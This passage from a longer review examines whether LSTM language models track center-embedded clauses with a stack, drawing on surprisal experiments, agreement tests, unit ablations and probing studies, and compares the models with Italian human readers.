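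| Stack | all open nouns, the latest on top | +6 | +6 | +12 |
| *Reported for the neural models* | | *about 0* | *clearly positive* | *positive* |

The thief is the nearest noun at both verbs, so a network that links each verb to the nearest noun favors "stole" both times. That helps the right order at the first verb and the wrong order at the second, and the two effects cancel. The 5-gram model, whose context no longer included the diamond by the second verb, also had a total indistinguishable from zero.

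An unordered set of nouns would explain the result at the first verb, because both nouns still lack a verb and so both verbs are equally probable. If "stole" comes first, it removes the thief from the set and leaves the diamond, which makes "glittered" probable. The reverse order makes "stole" just as probable. The order of the verbs should therefore have no effect at the second verb, but the effect there was large. Wilcox and colleagues argued against this explanation.

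A stack, by contrast, predicts the effect at the second verb, but it also predicts a preference for "stole" at the first, where the networks had no clear preference.

A single slot that holds the first noun, combined with a preference for recent words, fits both observations. At the first verb, "diamond" in the slot favors "glittered" and the more recent "thief" favors "stole", and the two preferences cancel because they have equal weight. By the second verb, the influence of "thief" has faded. The table assumes that "thief" now supplies an eighth of the network's expectation and "diamond" seven-eighths, which gives "glittered" 4.2 bits and "stole" 6.9. Such a slot is plausible. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, review evidence that LSTMs give undue weight to whether the first noun of a sentence is singular or plural, even when it isn't the subject. *Linguistic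 generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions critics who suspect that networks do well on agreement by making every verb agree with the first noun.

The single slot has two weaknesses as an explanation, though. The first is that it predicts too small an effect. With the invented numbers, the plain sentences ("The thief stole", "The diamond glittered") give a total of 12 bits, and a single slot can reach only 6 on the embedded ones even if the thief's influence vanishes. Wilcox and colleagues found effects about as large in the short embedded sentences as in the plain ones, and larger for the Google LSTM. If the first verb contributed little, the second must have contributed about as much as both plain sentences together, which is more than any mechanism in the table allows.

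The other weakness is distance. In "The diamond that the thief in the black mask", the thief is five words back when the first verb arrives. If its influence fades with every word, a model should favor "glittered" at both verbs, and the total should drop to nearly zero, but it stayed positive in all three neural models. So either the thief's influence drops when its verb arrives, which is already part of what a pop does, or something unrelated to memory added to the effect.

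### The transitivity confound

An obvious candidate for that extra factor is that "glittered" can't take the diamond as its object, so the wrong verb order breaks the grammar at the first verb. After "The diamond that the thief glittered", only a preposition can make the sentence grammatical, as in "The diamond that the thief glittered beside", so another verb can't come next.

So "stole" may be surprising in that position both because diamonds don't steal and because the sentence is already ungrammatical. Only the first reason is evidence of which noun the network retrieved. The second requires the network to detect that a relative clause is open and that its verb can't take an object, but not to remember which noun still needs a verb. This detection would work equally well however many words separated the thief from the verbs, so it could explain both the size of the effect and its persistence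 in the long sentences.

Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from broken grammar by testing a neutral verb such as "was", which suits a diamond and a thief equally well. If "was" is also far more surprising after "The diamond that the thief glittered" than after "The diamond that the thief stole", that difference does not come from matching nouns to verbs, and researchers could subtract it from the effect.

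*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* scores the two verbs as a single sequence, which makes the problem harder to see. A model can pass an item by using plausibility or transitivity at either verb, and a network with a memory slot for the first noun would pass every item.

Wilcox and colleagues did include a baseline without syntax, the 5-gram model, and it failed as expected. But its failure rules out only mechanisms that use as little context as a 5-gram. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, show why the choice of baseline matters. They reexamined a 2019 experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, who gave LSTMs a little extra training on one type of sentence, such as those with a particular kind of relative clause. Surprisal then fell more on new sentences of the same type than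 on sentences of other types, which looked like evidence that the networks represented syntax.

Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with models that look at no more than four words at a time, and with LSTMs whose extra training sentences had their words in random order. Both passed on six of the seven sentence types. Their effects were smaller than the original ones, but the original study had set no minimum size for an effect to count as a pass. They argue that if a model that can't represent syntax passes a test, passing isn't evidence that a model represents syntax. For the diamond sentences, a network would have to do better than a model with a single memory slot for the first noun.

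### Agreement instead of meaning

Number agreement avoids both problems. "The farmer that the parents love swims" needs "swims" because there is one farmer. Parents can swim too, so the meaning doesn't help. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences from templates, including many of this kind. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "swims" and "swim", and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

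They trained an LSTM on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia as the Gulordava LSTM, with the same settings, so it closely matches one of the networks in the diamond experiment. They also asked people online which sentence in each pair was more acceptable.

| Verb | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ("The farmer that the parents love **swims**") | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Inner ("The farmer that the parents **love** swims") | 84% | 50% | 78% |
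| Outer, without "that" | 52% | 50% | 82% |
| Inner, without "that" | 71% | 50% | 79% |

On the inner verb, which is right next to its subject, the LSTM did better than people when the sentence included "that" and worse when it didn't. On the outer verb, which requires remembering an earlier subject, it was at or near chance in both cases. A second LSTM, which also learned to label each word with its grammatical category, reached only 57% on the outer verb.

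Marvin and Linzen also break the outer-verb scores down by whether each noun was singular or plural. A wrong answer for a plural subject is a choice of the singular verb, so their figures can be turned into how often the LSTM and the participants chose a singular outer verb:

| First noun | Second noun | Correct verb | LSTM chose singular | People chose singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular (author) | singular (minister) | singular | 83% | 96% |
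| singular (author) | plural (ministers) | singular | 51% | 90% |
| plural (authors) | singular (minister) | plural | 82% | 23% |
| plural (authors) | plural (ministers) | plural | 50% | 20% |

Changing the first noun from singular to plural moved the LSTM's choice of verb by one percentage point, compared with at least 70 points for people. The LSTM's choice depended instead on the second noun, which isn't the verb's subject. In this test the network behaved like the nearest-noun mechanism with a bias towards singular verbs. A first-noun slot would have done better, and a stack much better.

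Yet a nearly identical network retained some information about "diamond" through the embedded clause about the thief. Both results would make sense if a noun's meaning survives an interruption better than its grammatical number does, perhaps because meaning helps predict more of the later words. A stack of nouns would recover meaning and number together.

The scores may understate the LSTM's ability. Marvin and Linzen note that, word by word, it typically gave the correct form the higher probability even where whole-sentence comparisons went badly. Its accuracy also varied by verb. In sentences as simple as "The author laughs" it averaged 94%, ranging from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". Difficulty with particular verbs can't account for a fall from 94% to 50%, however.

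### Nonsense sentences

Even in agreement tests, a network can use meaning to identify the subject. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", where a network could choose "bark" over "barks" because parks and neighborhoods don't bark. Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by substituting random words to make nine nonsense versions of every sentence in their test set. One version of "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" was "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The replacements ignored whether a verb takes an object, so a network couldn't rely on transitivity either.

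On the English sentences, their LSTMs scored 81.0% on the originals and 74.1% on the nonsense versions, while the 5-gram model fell from 63.4% to 43.4%. The LSTMs' average combines two constructions whose scores moved in opposite directions. Scores for pairs of verbs joined by a word like "and" rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the random replacements happened to remove some ambiguous words. Scores for sentences with a clause between subject and verb, as in center embedding, fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. Without help from meaning, the networks lost about half of their lead over guessing on these sentences.

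The other half of the lead is evidence of grammar, but not of a stack. The test set for this construction includes sentences like "girls who stayed at home were", where the network has to remember only one subject until its verb. A single slot is enough for that. The English set was also small, with 41 original sentences across both constructions.

The LSTMs did better in Italian. When a clause separated a noun from its verb, they scored 93.3% on original sentences and 92.5% on nonsense sentences, compared with 97.0% and 92.3% for native speakers. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that Italian's richer word endings help. Linzen and Baroni argue instead that, since other tests show these networks lack a full grammar, sentences on which the networks nearly match people probably don't require one.

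### What a decisive test would need

To distinguish a stack from a simpler memory, the test must at least include sentences with more than one level of embedding. At depth one, a memory with two fixed places, one for each noun, does everything a stack does, and the two rows in the first table are identical. Such a memory is finite-state, and it needs seven states if it records only whether each noun is singular or plural. Animal studies have the same limitation. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* acknowledges that, with only two pairs of brackets, crows could have produced center-embedded sequences without recursion, for instance by combining the usual positions of the brackets with learned pairings, so the study also tested them on longer sequences.

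Even with deep embedding, a network could pass without a stack if the test checks only the outermost verb. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes giving a model "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised" and comparing "was" with "were" as the next word, while varying the number of each noun and the depth. This is better than letting the model finish the sentence freely, since many endings would be acceptable. But the inner verbs are in the past tense, which doesn't show number, and a network can get "was" right at any depth by keeping "report" in a slot.

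Putting the sentence in the present tense fixes this: "The report that the senators that the journalist interviews criticize is wrong." The mechanisms now lead to different predictions, but only at one verb.

| Mechanism | "interviews" (journalist) | "criticize" (senators) | "is" (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | right | wrong | right, by luck |
| Unordered set | right, by majority | toss-up | right |
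| First-noun slot plus recency | right | wrong | right |
| Two slots, for the first and latest nouns | right | wrong | right |
| Stack | right | right | right |

The senators are neither the first noun nor the latest, and they differ in number from both, so every shortcut gives either "criticizes" or no answer. Of the eight ways to make three nouns singular or plural, only this pattern and its reverse have a middle noun that differs from the other two. If a test assigned the numbers at random, about three-quarters of its items would be weaker cases.

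The little evidence on the middle verb is unfavorable to recurrent networks. The LSTMs that Lakretz and colleagues trained on an artificial language failed on the middle verbs when the nesting was deeper than in training. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which recurrent language models scored below chance on the embedded verbs of nested sentences. A below-chance score is more informative than a score at chance, because it means another noun was controlling the verb.

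Test sentences also need new word combinations, since "diamond", "thief" and "stole" presumably appear together in news stories. Two recent papers show how to avoid familiar combinations, though neither is about center embedding. In one condition of *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026), the nouns in a test sentence never appear in the same training sentence as its verb. The subject also stands between two other nouns, as in "Behind the trucks the dog near the cats barks", so a network that matches the verb to either the first noun or the most recent one gets it wrong. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", and puts nouns of the opposite number between it and the verb.

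If a test does use meaning, both verbs should take an object, so that swapping them keeps the sentence grammatical. "The lawyer that the doctor treated sued the hospital" becomes "The lawyer that the doctor sued treated the hospital", which is odd only in its meaning. A higher surprisal at the second verb could then only come from the pairing of nouns with verbs. Researchers would have to report the surprisal at each verb separately, because a sum can hide a failure at the first. Madhusudan and colleagues compare plausible and implausible sentences at several depths, though in larger models than these.

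A network's hidden states can provide evidence beyond its behavior. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* trains a linear readout to recover each unclosed bracket from a network's frozen hidden states. A similar readout could test whether the hidden states encode the senators while the journalist's clause is still open. Success would show that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it would take a further experiment.

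### Can a soft stack still count?

Wilcox and colleagues claim only that their networks approximate a "soft notion of hierarchy", and arguably none of the awkward results above contradicts that. A soft stack would blend the item on top with the one beneath it. If the thief and the diamond each supplied half of the network's expectation at the first verb, and only the diamond remained after the thief's verb, the effects would be 0 and +6 bits. These values match the reported pattern at least as well as the single-slot account does.

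Dependence on particular words isn't a strong objection either, since even a network with a perfect stack would do worse with rarer pairs of nouns and verbs. People also depend on particular words. On Gulordava and colleagues' Italian sentences, native speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% on the originals to 88.4% on nonsense versions, nearly the same drop as the LSTMs'. Arehalli and Linzen (2024) note that speakers sometimes say things like "the key to the cabinets are rusty", and nobody concludes that English speakers have no grammar. Linzen and Baroni point out that some linguists already think of human grammar as a collection of tricks. On that view, people and networks may differ only in how many tricks they have and how good those tricks are.

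Calling a stack "soft" can explain away almost any result unless the claim rules something out. A soft stack should at least restore a noun's influence when its clause resumes, whatever the noun or feature. The filler-gap results meet this requirement better than the diamond sentences do. In all three neural models, the influence of "who" fell inside a relative clause and rose again after it, which fading alone can't produce. Number agreement in Marvin and Linzen's LSTM doesn't meet the requirement. The first noun's number should have had at least a weak effect on the outer verb, but they measured an effect of only one percentage point.

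## What happens inside a recurrent network as it reads nested sentences?

The diamond experiment and the agreement tests both measured a network's predictions. A noun's meaning seemed to survive an embedded clause, but its number did not. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked inside a network to find out how it keeps track of number. They chose Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, one of the networks in the diamond experiment. It has 1,300 units in two layers, where a unit is one memory cell together with its gates and its entry in the hidden state.

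### Removing one unit at a time

The researchers tested subject-verb agreement with sentences that vary the distance between the subject and the verb, from "The boy greets the guy" to "The boy near the car kindly greets the guy". They counted the network as correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet". They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They left out relative clauses at this stage because the verb inside the clause adds a second agreement to track.

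They then used ablation, disabling part of a system to see what stops working. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, reran the tests, restored the unit and moved on to the next. If the network spread a subject's grammatical number over hundreds of units, losing one would hardly matter.

Two units mattered far more than the rest. Both were in the second layer, at positions 776 and 988.

| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
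|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | little change |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | little change | 63.7% |

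"Little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Unit 988 matters only when the subject is singular, and unit 776 only when it is plural. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cars" in the third row an attractor, because it can cause the verb to take the wrong form. When an attractor stood between subject and verb, removing the relevant unit usually reduced the network's accuracy to near chance. On a set of sentences from real text, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

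### From the subject to the verb

To carry a number past an attractor, a unit has to store it at the right word, protect it and release it in time for the verb. The equation that lets an LSTM count also allows this:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

As before, *f* is the forget gate, *i* the input gate and *g* the candidate. Here is how the singular unit would ideally handle "The boy near the cars greets", with gates fully open (1) or shut (0). The network happens to store a singular subject as a negative number.

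| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell value afterwards | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| greets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell's old value and the input gate lets in the new one. At "cars", the input gate is closed, so the plural noun does not affect the cell. The output gate opens at "cars" because the network predicts the verb next.

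The stored value then has to favor one form of the verb. After "cars", the unit's entry in the hidden state is tanh(−1), or about −0.76. Suppose the unit's connection to "greets" has a weight of −2 and its connection to "greet" a weight of +2. The unit then adds 1.52 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.52 from the score of "greet". Because the network exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, the unit multiplies the ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" by about 21. These weights are invented, but the real ones also have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs.

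When Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates of the two units, they found this pattern, except that the input gate stayed partly open for one more word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compounds such as "the car doors", where the second noun determines the number. The plural unit mirrors the singular one, so its input gate opens for "boys" and not for "boy". The two units also tend to shut each other's gates, which makes the network less likely to signal singular and plural at once.

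### Units that follow the latest noun

Removing either unit did no harm in short sentences, so the network must also record number elsewhere. To find out where, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units just after the subject. They then applied the same classifier at later words of sentences like "The boy near the cars". It worked for a few words, but around "cars" its predictions became consistently wrong, because the other units had replaced the subject's number with that of the latest noun.

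Ten units in the second layer are short-range units, each of which holds whichever grammatical number came last. Disabling those ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than disabling random sets of ten. The network therefore has two ways to choose a verb form. It can use the short-range units or a few long-range units that hold the subject's number until the verb.

The long-range and short-range units can favor different verb forms. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the short-range units outweighed the long-range ones in those sentences. An agreement error therefore doesn't prove that the network has lost the subject's number.

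### A unit that follows the clause

The gates of a number unit need a signal for when to store a number and when to discard it. To look for this signal, the researchers trained a regression to predict from the network's activity how many phrases are open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". The researchers balanced the sentences so that a word's position did not predict its count. The regression accounted for 85% of the variation in the count on new sentences.

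Unit 1150, one of the units that contributed most, had a particularly clear pattern. Its activity stayed positive from the main subject to the main verb, then dropped sharply. The pattern held when a relative clause between them contained another verb, and even when two nouns and two verbs came between them.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. Suppose the weight to a forget gate is 5, the weight to an input gate is −5, and nothing else affects either gate. When unit 1150 is at 0.8, the forget gate is σ(4), or 0.98, and the input gate is σ(−4), or 0.02, so the number unit keeps nearly all of its value and new nouns barely change it. When unit 1150 is at −0.8, the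 two gates swap values, so the number unit loses most of its old value and can store the number of a new subject.

The causal evidence is weaker for the syntax units than for the number units. Disabling the whole group of syntax units lowered accuracy on sentences with attractors, but number units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose individual removal consistently reduced accuracy to chance on the hard sentences. Unit 1150 may therefore share its job with other units, and the evidence for its role comes mainly from its activity and connections.

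### Twenty Italian networks

A circuit in one network could be an accident of training. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in Italian in *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the final version of which appeared in *Cognition* in 2021. They switched to Italian mainly because Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM handles nested sentences better than the English one, and because English plural verbs look the same as infinitives and several other forms, which makes them far more common than singular ones.

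The researchers trained 19 more versions of the Italian LSTM on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, changing only the random starting weights. Disabling one unit significantly hurt every network's accuracy but never reduced it to chance. In the original network, for example, disabling unit 815 cut accuracy from 94% to 75% on plural subjects with a singular attractor. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and disabled the top one, then the top two, and so on up to ten.

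For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, and every network fell to chance after losing at most three. Removing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, meaning the networks chose the singular verb about nine times in ten. They did better throughout with a singular subject and a plural attractor. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that all 20 networks treat singular as the default and use their few long-range units mainly to remember that a subject is plural.

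In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the gate pattern that the researchers had found in English. The input gate opened at the subject and then stayed shut until the verb, while the forget gate stayed open. Seven of those networks used one unit for both singular and plural, positive for one and negative for the other.

The networks also developed long-range units for gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), the adjective has to be masculine to agree with "bambino". Disabling three units reduced average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with an intervening feminine noun and 52% for feminine subjects with an intervening masculine noun.

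So the network stores a noun's number and gender separately, whereas a stack of nouns would add and remove everything about a noun together. Separate storage could also explain how a network keeps the meaning of "diamond" through an embedded clause and still loses a noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues note that language models typically spread meaning over many units, but here number depends on very few. They suspect that the LSTM's gates encourage the network to use so few, because each gate acts directly on only one unit and a simple feature fits in one unit.

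### One channel for two subjects

If so few units carry number over a distance, the network should have none left to store the number of a second long-distance subject. The sentences used to test this each had two subjects and two verbs. The two subject-verb pairs were either successive, with the first finished before the second began, or nested, with one inside the other. The second subject was either next to its verb or separated from it by a phrase with another noun.

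| | Second subject next to its verb | Phrase between second subject and its verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The boy says the woman knows the dog. (Il ragazzo dice che la donna conosce il cane.) | The boy says the woman beside the son knows the dog. (Il ragazzo dice che la donna accanto al figlio conosce il cane.) |
| Nested | The boy that the daughter loves knows the farmer. (Il ragazzo che la figlia ama conosce il contadino.) | The boy that the daughter near the woman loves knows the farmer. (Il ragazzo che la figlia vicino alla donna ama conosce il contadino.) |

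Both nested sentences have depth one. In the short one, the inner subject is next to its verb, so the short-range units could supply its number. In the long one, "donna" comes between "figlia" and "ama", so the inner agreement also needs a long-range unit, which is already storing the outer subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues predicted good performance on both verbs of the successive sentences and on the outer verb of the nested ones, but poor performance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences. They made no prediction for the inner verb of the short nested sentences.

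They generated 4,096 sentences of each kind, varying whether each noun was singular or plural. In the successive sentences, the main number unit stored the first subject's number, returned to about zero after "dice", and then stored the second subject's number. The network made almost no errors on these sentences, even when the two subjects differed in number.

In the nested sentences, the unit kept the outer subject's number past the inner subject and verb. The network did better than chance on the outer verb even when the two subjects differed in number. It made more errors on the inner verb of the short nested sentences but still did better than chance.

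The network did worse than chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences. Lakretz and colleagues attribute the errors to the outer subject, whose number the unit was still carrying. If the outer subject is "the boys" and the inner subject is "the daughter", the network usually prefers "love" to "loves" after "the daughter near the woman". A network that had only lost the inner subject's number would have been right about half the time or fallen back on the singular.

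The inner subject is always closer to its verb than the outer subject is to its own, so distance can't explain why the inner verb is harder. The second most important unit in the original Italian network didn't help with the inner verb, because it also stored the outer subject's number, though less reliably. The third showed no clear long-range storage.

The English results only partly fit this account. When Lakretz and colleagues tested the original English LSTM on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", it did worse than chance on the inner verb in two of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns. In both, the inner subject differed in number from the nouns on either side of it, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The long-range units then store the number of "keys" and the short-range units the number of "cabinets", so both are plural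 when the verb should be singular.

In the short nested sentences, however, the English network did worse on the outer verb than on the inner one, with an error rate above 20% in every combination. Interference from the short-range units may contribute, since they also respond to verbs and have just taken their number from "holds". But the errors also occurred when both subjects had the same number, so a mismatch in number can't be the whole cause. This result is closer to Marvin and Linzen's, though they scored whole sentences instead of single verbs, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

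In English, the network's difficulty also depends on the kind of noun phrase it reads. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, report that its error rate was 22% higher on sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on sentences like "The boy that she likes is smiling". A plain stack wouldn't account for this difference, because it returns its items in the same order no matter how similar they are.

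### The same sentences for Italian readers

The circuit suggested what errors people might make if they also had few channels for tracking grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues ran a matched experiment with 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers. The students read sentences shown one word every half second and pressed a key as soon as they noticed a mistake.

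Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions. A third were correct, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and a third were fillers, many with a different kind of mistake. One sentence with a verb in the wrong number used the plural "accolgono" instead of the singular "accoglie", as in the English "The brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". Because each of these sentences had only one wrong verb, the researchers could tell whether a missed mistake was in the inner or the outer verb.

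This table compares the network with the students when the two subjects differed in number. Chance is an error rate of 50%.

| Sentence | Verb | Network | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | second | almost no errors | few errors |
| Successive, long | second | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested, short | inner | better than chance, worse than on the outer verb | worse than on the outer verb |
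| Nested, short | outer | better than chance | better than on the inner verb |
| Nested, long | inner | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |
| Nested, long | outer | better than chance | better than on the inner verb |

Like the network, the students had little trouble with successive sentences, made more errors in nested sentences when the subjects differed in number, and found the inner verb harder than the outer one. This pattern confirmed the researchers' first prediction for people. It is surprising if distance makes agreement hard.

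The main difference was on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where the students stayed above chance by a small margin (p = 0.028). The second prediction, that a longer inner agreement would make a mismatch between subjects significantly more harmful, held for the network but not for the students. The students made more errors on the longer sentences, but the added length didn't significantly increase the effect of a mismatch.

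The network chose between two forms of a verb, whereas the students had to notice a mistake as the sentence went by, and could miss one through a lapse of attention. The students also had 40 practice sentences in each session and feedback after every trial. Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, argues that such comparisons are unfair to the models, which received neither instructions nor training in the task. That could matter here, because the students scored only just above chance.

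The amount of training text is a less likely explanation. Lakretz and colleagues point out that children hear at most 30 million words in their first three years, and the network's training text was more than twice that long. Long nested sentences are rare in both. They suggest that people and networks may differ in degree, with networks able to handle one long-distance agreement at a time and people two.

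### A register that follows clauses

At the inner verb of the long nested sentence, a stack would have the daughter on top and the boy underneath, so it would supply the daughter's number first and the boy's second. The number unit instead supplies the boy's number at both verbs. In this case, the network keeps the outer noun's number and loses the inner noun's.

Running out of room doesn't by itself rule out a stack, because Hewitt and colleagues' hand-built LSTM would also have no place for a second noun if it had only one slot. But a stack with one slot is the same as a register, a memory that holds a single item. They differ only when there is a second item to put on top, and the Italian network has no room for one.

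The Italian network also lacks the hand-built design's mechanism for hiding older items. In the hand-built design, the output gate exposes only the top of the stack, so an outer noun has no effect while an inner noun is waiting for its verb. In the Italian network, the outer subject's number usually determines the number predicted for the inner verb.

The diamond experiment showed a similar weakness, since "diamond" seemed to influence the choice of the first verb as well as the second. "The diamond that the thief in the black mask stole glittered" has the same structure as the long nested sentences. In both experiments, the outer noun remained available until its own verb but interfered with the inner one.

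Still, the register is more sophisticated than a slot for the first noun, which could explain much of the diamond result. In the successive sentence "Il ragazzo dice che la donna conosce il cane", such a slot would keep the number of "ragazzo" throughout, but the number unit dropped it after "dice" and stored the number of "donna". In nested sentences, the unit kept the outer noun's number past the inner verb until the outer verb. A unit that always dropped its number at the first verb, or never dropped it, could not handle both kinds of sentence. The network must therefore be sensitive to which verb completes the outer clause, a hierarchical distinction, though one that covers only a single level.

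Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't process nesting recursively. A recursive mechanism would handle inner and outer clauses the same way, but this network uses long-range units for the outer agreement and short-range units for the inner one. They compare the circuit to the augmented transition network, an early computer model of sentence processing that kept a phrase in a register called HOLD until it found the phrase's place in the sentence. Users of that model also found it unclear how to extend the register to several long dependencies at once.

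By the same reasoning, the middle verb should be the hardest at depth two. In "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", long-range units can link "dog" to "ran" and short-range units can link "mouse" to "bit", but neither can link "cat" to "chased". The LSTMs that Lakretz and colleagues trained on an artificial language with deep nesting failed on middle verbs when the nesting was deeper than in training.

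### Units in a network trained on deep nesting

Lakretz, Dehaene and King attribute the small number of long-range units partly to the training text, where long nested agreements are so rare that one channel is enough for nearly every sentence. They also report that networks of different sizes all developed a similarly small circuit, so adding units doesn't by itself add channels.

Deep nesting is common in the artificial language, so the language can be used to test the effect of rarity. Lakretz and colleagues disabled the units of an LSTM trained on it one at a time and checked every verb in sentences with up to five nested pairs. Disabling any single unit had little effect on the innermost verb at any depth, which fits the idea that many short-range units together handle that verb. For other verbs, disabling unit 23 often reduced accuracy on singular subjects to about chance. In sentences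 with five pairs, disabling any one of six other units also reduced it to about chance on some verbs.

Training on deep nesting changed what the network stored. The Italian number unit held only the outer subject's number, whereas unit 23 held the numbers of three nouns at once. Lakretz, Dehaene and King call this code "fractal" and predict that every added noun makes the earlier ones harder to recover. Frequent nesting produced a rough, shallow stack in one unit, but not a memory that worked at greater depths.

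### Reading the contents of a stack

Ablation is good at finding information stored in a few units, but it can miss information spread over many. Probing is better suited to finding spread-out information. It involves training a small classifier to predict some property from a frozen network's hidden states. Lakretz, Dehaene and King describe a study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues probed a language model and found that its top layer stored most of the information about a subject's number and could preserve it over several words.

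The regression on the English LSTM recovered the number of open phrases but not which phrases they were. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) also tests for the depth of a stack, in transformers trained on languages that a few counters can handle. The study usefully checks its probes on a transformer compiled from a known program. But a probe could also recover depth from a network that only counted, so the results are weaker evidence of a stack than the title suggests.

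To show that a network uses a stack, we need evidence that it represents which items are open and in what order. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) came close to showing this, as their probe recovered the type of an earlier bracket far better when that bracket was still open. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* tests this more directly, with a separate probe target for each of the five positions in the stack.

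The probes could read all five brackets in FSRM, the recurrent model the paper proposes. In the comparison models, they mostly read only the top bracket or failed to read brackets that had been open for a long time. A network needs only the top bracket to predict the next closing one. The four underneath matter only later, so a network that encodes them is storing information for future use, as a stack does.

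FSRM also lost less accuracy than the other models at new depths. The researchers trained the models on strings with at most five brackets open at once and tested them on strings of the same length with up to ten. The result is encouraging because earlier recurrent networks did badly at unfamiliar depths. But a smaller drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than near-perfect accuracy, and FSRM learned from bracket strings, in which nesting is constant, rather than ordinary text.

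To test whether FSRM uses what it stores, researchers could overwrite only the part of the hidden state that encodes the second bracket from the bottom, say from round to square. If the hidden state works as a stack, the network's predictions should change only when it gets down to that level, where it should predict a square closing bracket instead of a round one. The equivalent test on an English network would change "senators" to "senator" in the hidden state while the journalist's clause was still open, then check whether only the middle verb changed.

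## Do human readers use a stack for these sentences?

In Futrell and colleagues' completion test, people did much worse on sentences of depth two than on sentences of depth one. A reader with a stack would do about equally well on both, so long as the stack had room for a third noun. A network that fails at depth two therefore falls short of English grammar, but it may still match English speakers. The pattern in human errors also gives researchers evidence about what readers store.

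### Knowing a grammar and using it

In 1963 the psychologist George Miller and Noam Chomsky distinguished knowing a grammar from being able to use it with limited memory. Linguists call the knowledge competence and the behavior performance. English speakers could know rules that allow unlimited nesting and still run out of memory at the third noun, just as someone who knows how to multiply may fail to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper. According to *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (Hahn, Futrell and colleagues, 2022), the early models built on this idea limited the size of the reader's stack, or the number of parts of a sentence that a reader could hold at once.

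Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, object that a fixed memory limit can't explain why the difficulty varies so much. Training helps small children and adults understand sentences with one relative clause, and better-educated people understand complex nested sentences better. Spanish and English readers also differ in how hard they find center embedding. Christiansen and Chater conclude that people learn to handle nesting from the nested sentences they meet, and that they don't need a general mechanism for nesting to handle a limited amount of it. Their argument applies equally to networks that handle only the depths they saw in training.

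### How deep people nest

People get little practice with multiple center-embedding. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analyzed 119 real examples of depth two or more from seven European languages, including English, German and Latin. The deepest written examples had depth three, and there were thirteen of them according to the Wikipedia article *Center embedding*. In speech, nesting beyond depth one was practically absent. *Multilinear Grammar* (2016) describes a search for center-embedded "who" and "whose" clauses in a corpus of informal spoken English. In the only clear candidate, the speaker trailed off before finishing the outer clause.

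Clauses can be nested more deeply at the end of a sentence than in the middle. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that each further level of nesting at the end is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth level.

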